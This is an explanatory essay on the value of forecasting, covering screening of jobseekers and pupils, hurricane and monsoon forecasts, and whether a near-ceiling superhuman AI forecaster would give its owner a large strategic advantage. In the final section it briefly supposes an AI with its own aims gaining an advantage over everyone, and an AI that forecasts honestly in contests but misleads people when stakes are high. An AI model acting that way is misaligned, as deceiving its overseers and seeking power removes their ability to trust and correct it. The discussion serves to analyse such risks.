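The ratio of 22 also depends heavily on the units. Another 1,000 places is a 50% expansion of the programme, while a correlation of 0.31 is only 3% higher than one of 0.30. If the district instead increased both by 10%, the extra places would add about $220,000 and the better predictions about $145,000, a ratio of 1.5. Perdomo's result is therefore a strong argument for expanding tiny programmes only where places are reasonably cheap.

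His model also assumes that the treatment helps most people and that the planner can predict who will benefit. Many real systems instead predict who is at risk, and the pupils most likely to drop out may not be the ones tutoring helps most.

### Finding the people who are worst off

Some agencies want to reach the people in greatest need, even if others would benefit more. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) measures success by the share of this group that an agency finds. It measures accuracy by the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain (R², the square of the correlation).

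The table applies their formula to an agency that can screen 15% of the population and wants to find the worst-off 15%. The two middle columns give the extra share of the worst-off it would find, in percentage points, for each point added in very small steps.

| R² now | Per extra point of screening | Per extra point of R² | Prediction-access ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
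| 15% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 3.3 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

Before accounting for costs, better prediction beats other uses of the money only when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". The first mile is valuable because correlation is the square root of R², as it was for a government exactly at its threshold for building flood defences. Increasing R² from zero to 1% raises the correlation from zero to 0.1, but increasing it from 15% to 16% raises the correlation only from 0.39 to 0.40. In the last mile, the share of the worst-off that the agency misses shrinks with the square root of the unexplained variation, so removing the last of that variation helps a great deal.

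When outcomes are mostly noise, no forecast can explain nearly all of the variation. If the best possible forecast could explain only 20% of it, that forecast would fall in the middle of the table, where an extra percentage point of screening capacity finds more people than an extra point of accuracy.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the theory on records of 274,515 German jobseekers who became unemployed between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on the early years and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work, which is typical of forecasts about people's lives. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of these cases, and screening 25% would find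 56%. Finding three quarters of them would require screening about 40% of jobseekers.

The researchers found that screening 10 percentage points more of the jobseekers generally helped more than raising R² by 10 points. But if the agency had been choosing people at random, the gain in R² helped more, as long as the agency could screen at least a tenth of jobseekers. The researchers also tried a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. Its R² was 5% lower than the full model's, and it was 1% to 8% less successful at finding the long-term unemployed. An agency could make up that difference by screening more people, so it can compare the cost of the extra interviews with that of running the complex model.

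### Scores that nobody has to act on

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its schools a dropout risk score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 facts about the pupil. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. In a 2023 evaluation, Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores ranked pupils accurately by risk, but they couldn't rule out that the system had no effect on graduation. They also argued that the state could have directed help just as well using only information about schools and districts.

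Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) studied this last point in general. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises their result that choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high.

Suppose a district has $1 million, tutoring costs $500 per pupil, and scoring all 100,000 pupils for dropout risk costs $500,000. Without tutoring, 40% of pupils will drop out in a tenth of the schools and 5% in the rest. If the district skips the scores and tutors 2,000 random pupils in the high-dropout schools, it reaches 800 future dropouts. If it buys the scores, it can afford to tutor only 1,000 pupils, and even if 60% of them would have dropped out, it reaches only 600.

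If every school instead had the same dropout rate, 8.5%, tutoring 2,000 random pupils would reach 170 future dropouts. The scores would then be worth buying, because using them to fill 1,000 places reaches 250. The scores are also a better buy with a larger budget, because their fixed cost takes a smaller share of it and the district eventually runs out of pupils in the high-dropout schools.

More accurate predictions can take more time as well as more money. After three months, a jobs office knows much more about who will struggle to find work than it did on the first day, but by then the people at highest risk have gone three months without help. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that acting early can be better when a few people are at much higher risk than the rest, or when the budget is large enough to help many people.

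### What better weather forecasts were worth

In weather forecasting, by contrast, modest improvements seem to have repaid their cost many times over. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) covers the 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. Counties with forecasts of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection than counties with milder forecasts. Among counties that had similar winds, damage was over $220 million higher per county where the forecast was 8 to 10 metres per second too low than where it was about right.

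In 2007 Congress ordered a programme to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in predicted wind speed had been falling by about 0.4% a year and have since fallen by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that the faster progress has cut the total cost of a hurricane by 19%, or $2 billion on average. The programme spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, so the average saving from a single hurricane is about eight times that amount. Better satellites and computers might have produced some of the progress anyway, but the gap between savings and spending is large enough to allow for that.

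Better wind forecasts have diminishing returns in Molina and Rudik's model, because the value of a small improvement is proportional to the uncertainty that remains. The average standard deviation of the forecasts is 1.4 metres per second. Halving it would save about $8.1 million in each county that experiences hurricane-force winds, and eliminating the rest would save another $2.7 million. An earlier draft of their paper reported increasing returns and savings of only 5%, so the results depend a good deal on the method.

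Forecasts of ordinary hot and cold days matter too. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared US deaths over twelve years with temperature forecasts. More people died when a forecast was too mild, but no fewer died when it was too extreme, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out. They estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year. Each further degree of error removed would save as many lives as the last if deaths rise in proportion to the error, but fewer if they rise with its square.

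### Monsoon forecasts for farmers

The best experimental evidence comes from India, where farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, randomly divided 250 villages in Telangana into three groups. One received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead, another an offer of insurance, and the third neither.

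The forecast was for an average year. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon responded by planting more land and more cash crops, and those who had expected an early one planted less land. Farmers whose expectations were already right changed nothing, as the theory of information value predicts. Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the forecast villages, and an overall index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Other studies found gains of 0.11 from a large irrigation scheme and 0.02 from emergency loans, and forecasts are much cheaper than either. The welfare result is only just significant (p = 0.048) and comes from one season. It also measures the value of a good forecast where farmers had no useful long-range one, so it doesn't show what a slightly better forecast would add.

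In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival to about 38 million farmers. A pilot in 2024 had reached 9.45 million, according to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, a registry entry by PxD, a non-profit that worked on the project. To match the benefit of that expansion through accuracy alone, the organisers would have had to make each forecast four times as valuable to the farmers already receiving it.

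*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's Brier score was 5% to 10% better than that of long-run averages in tests covering 2000–2024. But farmers know more than the averages show, because they can see whether the rains have started. In one region, if the monsoon had not arrived by 26 June, the averages gave it a 9% chance of arriving in the following week, while a calculation that allowed for the delay gave 42%. At longer lead times, the AI models alone were no more accurate than this second method, so the ministry's forecasts combined the two. The value of a new forecast therefore depends on how much it improves on what its users already know.

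There is still little evidence that the 2025 forecasts helped. In telephone surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Aitken and colleagues reasonably argue that changed decisions are a better test than one season's harvest, since a farmer who sensibly insures against drought may earn less in a wet year. But the surveys had no comparison group, and some farmers adjust their plans every year. A randomised trial in the state of Odisha compared farmers who received phone calls and texts with farmers who received only texts, so its results, not yet published, will measure the value of the calls rather than of the forecasts. In May, Mukherjee (2026) reported in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* that India's weather agency had since launched its own AI monsoon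 model.

### A budget comparison to copy

Suppose a jobs office sees 100,000 new jobseekers a year, of whom 15,000 will be out of work for more than a year. It interviews the 15,000 people with the worst forecasts, using a model with an R² of 15%. By Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' formula, it finds about 4,800 of the people it is looking for. Half of those go on a training course, and the courses have empty places. The office now has another $200,000 a year to spend. It can compare its options in five steps:

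1. Choose one result to count, here the number of high-risk people who get training.
2. Work out the present result, which is 2,400.
3. Change one thing at a time, and spend the same amount on each option.
4. Multiply the number of extra people found by the share who will get training.
5. Divide the cost by the extra people trained, and repeat the calculation after each purchase.

| Use of $200,000 a year | Extra people found | Extra people trained | Cost per extra person trained |
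|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 more interviews at $100 each | 480 | 240 | $830 |
| Better data, raising R² from 15% to 17% | 200 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Reminders and travel money, raising attendance from 50% to 60% | 0 | 480 | $420 |

The better data would match the extra interviews only if it cost about $83,000. An office that compared the options only by the number of people found would rank the reminders last, although they do the most good. Relying on that count is the most common error in valuing forecasts, because a risk score has no value until someone acts differently because of it. Wisconsin's schools show how easily this error happens.

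The ranking would change if the office had no model and chose people at random. Gaining the first 2 points of R² would then identify about 830 more high-risk people, while 2,000 more interviews would identify 300. The ranking would also change if the same $200,000 improved the forecasts of five such offices. Better prediction would then get 500 more people trained at $400 each, making it the cheapest option. Interviews don't get cheaper with scale in this way, because each one helps one office find one person. This largely explains why better forecasts look like a bargain for hurricanes, where one forecast serves every county on the coast, and often a poor buy for welfare offices.

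In the example, raising R² from 17% to 19% would find nearly as many extra people as raising it from 15% to 17%, but it would probably cost much more. If errors in a regression's weights lower its R² by 1 point with 10,000 past cases, adding 10,000 cases will gain about half a point, and adding another 20,000 will gain only a quarter of a point. Each point therefore costs four times as much at the second step. Beyond that, only new variables can help, and the office has presumably already bought the cheapest useful ones. It should get a new quote before planning on another 2 points.

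## Would a superhuman forecaster near the ceiling gain a large strategic advantage?

Suppose a government or a company had an AI that forecast world events better than any human and came close to the predictability ceiling. This would be a large strategic advantage if it let the owner reliably beat rivals in business, politics or war. Some people also worry that an AI with its own aims might gain such an advantage over everyone. AI systems already roughly match top human forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, so the answer depends on how much more accurate they can become and what anyone could do with the extra accuracy.

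### The case for no

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy and that most of the remaining error is irreducible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that computers outclass people at chess because chess depends on fast calculation, as few real-world tasks do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially humans who work in teams with simple automated tools.

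The word "meaningfully" makes this prediction hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. That allowance could decide whether the prediction holds, since correcting calibration alone can improve a Brier score by 0.01 or more. Parity with top humans doesn't refute the prediction, which is about outperforming them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out their current position in four theses in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, none of which revises the prediction. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves.

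Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence helps less as the horizon grows. Predicting events further ahead takes more skill, but beyond some point they are so unpredictable that a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They therefore expect AI to have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as engineering, and a much smaller one in long-term strategy. They also object to comparing AI with unaided humans. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

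Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored only about 0.85 above, yet they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that long-horizon jobs depend less on intelligence. But in the same data, chief executives of larger companies had scored higher than those of smaller ones, which suggests that intelligence does help. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests instead that companies may accept a less intelligent chief executive in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. An AI might not have to trade one for the other.

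### What chaos rules out

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives a physical reason to expect low ceilings. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, and greater intelligence can't replace the missing measurements. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than historical averages for the same place. Better measurements help only a little. If the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows fivefold with each bounce, measuring its position 100 times more precisely lets you predict fewer than three extra bounces.

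Chaos alone doesn't show that AI would gain little, because the world is just as chaotic for humans, yet humans make plans that work, and some people are much better at it than others. To show that AI would gain little, you would also have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities. Heninger and Johnson argue only that some abilities have low ceilings, and they accept that many tasks leave ample room above human performance. AI Impacts compares the possibilities to three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, they are far from perfect at chess, and nobody can plan many bounces ahead in pinball. The dispute is about how much of geopolitics resembles chess and how much resembles pinball.

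Some events are hard to predict for reasons other than chaos. The slow movements of rock that lead to earthquakes probably take more than 100,000 years to become chaotic, according to AI Impacts. Earthquakes are hard to predict in large part because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault, so better instruments could raise the ceiling on forecast accuracy.

Chaos can also leave averages predictable. AI Impacts reports that chaos in networks of neurons can make their exact activity unpredictable in less than a second, but an election adds up millions of people's choices. If ten million voters each chose between two candidates by tossing a coin, each candidate would almost always get within 0.05 percentage points of half the votes. Real elections are less predictable because voters influence one another. A single leader's decision to invade a neighbour doesn't average out, and neither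 do many of the events that matter most to strategists.

### How far people might be from the limit

Even if forecast accuracy has a limit, people may be far from it, as Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than the other forecasters were 100 days before. Over the first two years, forecasters in teams also beat equally trained people working alone by 0.02 to 0.10 points on Brier's original scale, or 0.01 to 0.05 on the modern one. These results show that ordinary forecasters were well short of the ceiling, but not how far short the best teams are.

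Sotala expects AI to do better partly because it can consider more causes at once. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors, while computer models can include thousands of variables. But one of Klein's examples is a professor who used only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. If three variables capture most of what anyone can predict, thousands more may add little, as they did in the Fragile Families Challenge.

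Sotala also mentions that superforecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5%, so they could make finer distinctions than that. Those distinctions added little accuracy, however, since such rounding raises a calibrated forecaster's Brier score by only about 0.0002.

In an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander tries to estimate the limit of forecasting accuracy. He gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will end up far beyond top humans. He uses a scale on which the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. He guesses the best possible AI's score using three analogies, which he calls anchors. For each, he takes events that a prediction market prices at 50% and that do happen, and estimates the average probability the AI would give them.

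| How far the best possible AI surpasses humans | Its score | Average probability for events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| As far as betting markets surpassed simple sports models | 56 | 54% |
| As far as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, surpassed professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As far as the best chess play surpasses top human players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander warns that some of the conversions are rough and relied on AI for the arithmetic. The second anchor also depends on Samotsvety's own account of its record. The third is the weakest because chess involves no chance, so the gap between human and perfect play is very weak evidence of how much of world politics is noise.

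### What 54% means

Moving from 50% to 54%, which Alexander expects some readers to find disappointing, requires revising individual forecasts by much more than four points. The 54% is an average over the events that happen, and the forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones those will be. Suppose she is calibrated and changes every 50% price to either 54% or 46%, equally often. Of the events that happen, she will have given 54% to slightly more than half and 46% to the rest, for an average of only 50.3%.

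Let p be her forecast for an event that the market prices at 50%, and let V be her average squared revision.

- Events with a forecast of p happen a fraction p of the time. Her average forecast for the events that happen is therefore the average of p² divided by the average of p.
- If the market is calibrated too, the average of p is 0.5, and the average of p² is 0.25 + V.
- Dividing gives 0.5 + 2V.

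An average of 54% therefore means V is 0.02, which is also her Brier gain. This corresponds to a typical revision of 14 percentage points. For example, she might say 64% half the time and 36% the other half.

| Average for events that happen | Brier gain | Typical revision | Growth per even-money bet | Typical final wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.02 | 14 points | 0.04 | 55 times the start |
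| 56% | 0.03 | 17 points | 0.06 | 400 times |
| 62% | 0.06 | 24 points | 0.12 | 160,000 times |

The last two columns are for a bettor who makes independent bets one after another at full Kelly stakes, with no costs and no effect on prices. They use the small-edge approximation, which slightly understates growth.

Alexander's conversion may be generous. He meant his first anchor to match the betting market's lead over the simple model in sports, but in American football that lead was only about 0.009. With a gain of that size, a forecaster would give events that happen an average probability of just 51.8%, but a bettor would still typically multiply their money by six over 100 bets.

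A gain of 0.02 could also easily go unnoticed in a forecasting contest. With 99 questions, as in Metaculus's spring season, it would reach statistical significance only a little over a quarter of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could therefore seem to hold for years while someone was making a lot of money from that gain.

There is already some evidence that market prices are short of the ceiling. Alur and colleagues tested a combination of AI forecasts and market prices, and it beat the prices alone by about a quarter of the gain in the first anchor.

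### From accuracy to advantage

The 55-fold gain depends on having 100 independent bets. Over 20 bets, the same forecaster would typically double her money or a little more, with about a one in four chance of losing some of it. Governments make few decisions as important as whether to fight a war or join an alliance, so a national leader with excellent forecasts could easily do worse than a lucky rival.

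Shared errors reduce the gain further. If the results of the 100 bets had a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth only about nine independent bets, and the 55-fold gain would shrink to about 1.4-fold. Forecasts about AI show how errors can be shared. Alexander reports in November that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias, though a single example proves little. A government that relied on such forecasts could be wrong about jobs, cyber defence and military technology at the same time.

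An AI that copies market prices also copies all their errors, so it could do well in a forecasting contest without giving its owner any edge. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system had relied heavily on market-based information.

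The size of a market also limits how much a forecaster can earn from it. If every 10,000 contracts bought raise the average price by 1 cent, as in the earlier example, the most anyone can expect to make from a contract that is 14 cents too cheap is $4,900. A hundred such markets would yield $490,000, which is a lot for a private bettor but negligible for a government. The markets for shares and currencies can absorb far more money, but trading firms with large research budgets have already corrected many of the pricing errors there.

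Rivals can buy good AI too. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Suppose AI takes two years to improve steadily from the level of the best humans to a Brier score 0.02 better. A leader who is six months ahead would then be 0.005 ahead of the next competitor. Over 100 independent bets at that rival's prices, this lead would typically multiply her money by 2.7, compared with 55 for a lead of the full 0.02.

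This supports Barak and Edelman's view that we should compare AI with people who have AI too. But the comparison assumes that those people get forecasts as good as the ones the AI acts on. A company might keep its best model for its own use. An AI with its own aims might also forecast honestly in contests but mislead people when the stakes were high, and people couldn't detect this from its contest scores.

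AI can give someone an advantage by being faster and cheaper than human forecasters, even if it is no more accurate. Alexander says a superforecasting team charges thousands of dollars and takes weeks to work on one problem. With $1 million, a government could ask such a team 200 questions at $5,000 each, or ask an AI 125,000 questions at the $8 he paid for a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that humans are slow but think this is irrelevant in most areas. That seems too strong for a crisis, where a forecast that takes three weeks may arrive after the decision. Still, everyone can afford an $8 forecast, so it gives a lasting advantage only to someone who uses it better than others do.

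The value also depends on how close the decision-maker's estimate is to the threshold for changing the decision. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50% chance of winning a war and would fight only if the chance were above 80%. By the bell-curve formula, forecasts that typically move its estimate by 14 points are worth less than 0.1% of the difference between victory and defeat, because they would very rarely change its decision. If its threshold were 50%, the same forecasts would be worth almost 6%.

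Finally, somebody has to act on the forecast. Alexander finds that politicians are hard to persuade, and he expects far more benefit from getting leaders to use forecasts at all than from making the forecasts better. Near the threshold, a forecast with a quarter of the Brier gain of a stronger one is worth half as much. A leader who always follows the weaker forecast gets five times as much value as one who follows the stronger forecast one time in ten. Better hurricane forecasts saved so much money in Molina and Rudik's study partly because officials spend more on protection when the predicted winds are stronger. An AI acting on its own wouldn't have to persuade a politician, but it would need the power to act. It might also influence events instead of predicting them, and forecasting scores don't measure that ability.

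### When plans can change

Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons matters most if a strategist needs to see far ahead, and often she doesn't. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) models someone who has to keep adapting to changing conditions. In each period, she loses an amount that grows with the square of the distance between her position and the best one for current conditions. Changing position causes a further loss that grows with the square of the move, so she loses more from one large move than from several small ones that cover the same distance. She also gets fresh forecasts of every future period.

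Her best policy is to move to a weighted average of her present position and the best positions she expects for the current and later periods. Suppose that moving by one unit costs as much as being one unit out of place for one period, and that she values each period 5% less than the one before. The formula then gives these weights:

| What she takes into account | Weight |
|---|---|
| Her present position | 39% |
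| Conditions in the current period | 39% |
| Conditions one period ahead | 14% |
| Conditions two periods ahead | 5% |
| Everything later | 3% |

If moving cost four times as much, conditions three or more periods ahead would still have a combined weight of only 8%. The distant future matters little to her because she can adjust when it is closer and her forecasts of it are better. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021), the published version, describes short-run forecasts as a partial substitute for long-run ones.

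Their main real-world example is hurricane track forecasting. Between 1970 and 2015, errors fell most for forecasts made at least two days ahead. But for users who could change their plans fairly cheaply, the smaller improvements in shorter-range forecasts accounted for much of the gain in value. Even for users who found it very expensive to change plans, improvements in forecasts made more than four days ahead accounted for less than 15% of the gain.

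Planners nevertheless tend to want long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Statisticians found that his unit's month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

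This result supports both sides of the argument. If short-range accuracy matters most, an AI can be very useful even though chaos makes the distant future unpredictable. But a rival with poor long-range forecasts also loses little, as long as it can change course. The exceptions are choices that are hard to reverse. The American Economic Association's summary of the research gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops halfway through the season. Starting a war or committing to a weapon that takes ten years to build is also hard to reverse.

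Millner and Heyen also say that their model suits individuals and firms better than actors large enough to change their own environment. A superpower is that large, and so is an AI company whose decisions affect how fast its rivals move. A long-range forecast may be more valuable to such actors than the model implies, because they may still be able to change the predicted outcome.

### Choosing questions and policies

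Forecasting contests use questions that somebody else has written and that will have clear answers. A government also has to decide which questions to ask and what to do about the answers.

Choosing a policy requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a certain party wins an election. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

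Even perfect conditional forecasts can give bad advice. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election.

- If it is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning, and there is a 60% chance of a recession whoever wins.
- If it is strong, the opposition has a 20% chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance of a recession whoever wins.

A perfect forecaster who doesn't yet know the state of the economy will give a 50% chance of a recession if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses. Both figures are correct and would earn the best possible average score. But a voter who voted for the government to avoid a recession would be making a mistake, because the election result doesn't affect the economy.

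An AI could reduce this problem by making separate forecasts for each state of the economy and for other factors that might affect both the election and a recession. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander found no studies of how well it works. This approach is hard to test because history happens only once, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

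Asking the right question can be worth more than answering it precisely. Suppose nobody has considered a threat that would cause $1 billion of damage, and spending $20 million would prevent it. If the threat has a 5% chance of occurring, noticing it and acting on it is worth $30 million on average. The forecast can be crude, because any estimate above 2% justifies the spending.

Alexander expects an AI that forecasts better to also be better at noticing such threats and devising policies, and he thinks these abilities would reinforce each other. If an AI made an organisation 20% more effective at each of finding questions, forecasting and choosing responses, and the effects multiplied, the organisation would get 73% more value. A contest score would reflect only the part of this gain due to forecasting.

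Forecasting and strategic ability may not improve together. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Forecasting is much easier to check than strategy, because each forecast can eventually be compared with the outcome, so a superhuman forecaster might still be a mediocre strategist.

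### How long a lead would last

The sceptics' strongest remaining point is that a low ceiling makes it easier for rivals to catch up, since a leader at the limit can't improve further. Once a rival's Brier score is within 0.0004 of the limit, the leader's advantage is worth only about 8% over 100 independent bets, instead of a 55-fold gain.

The strongest reply is that a temporary lead may be enough, because someone who uses it to become much richer or more powerful keeps those gains after her rivals' forecasts improve. The outcome then depends on how many independent decisions she can make before they catch up.

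Suppose a leader has a Brier advantage of 0.02 for six months. If she makes one large independent decision a week, she has 26 chances to use it, and her resources would typically grow a little less than threefold. If she makes 20 a week, she has 520 chances, and her growth would be limited by how much money or power each decision could absorb. A government deciding on wars and alliances is closer to the first case, and may not make even one such decision a week. A company that uses the same AI for trading, research and cyber operations may be closer to the second, provided its decisions don't all go wrong together.
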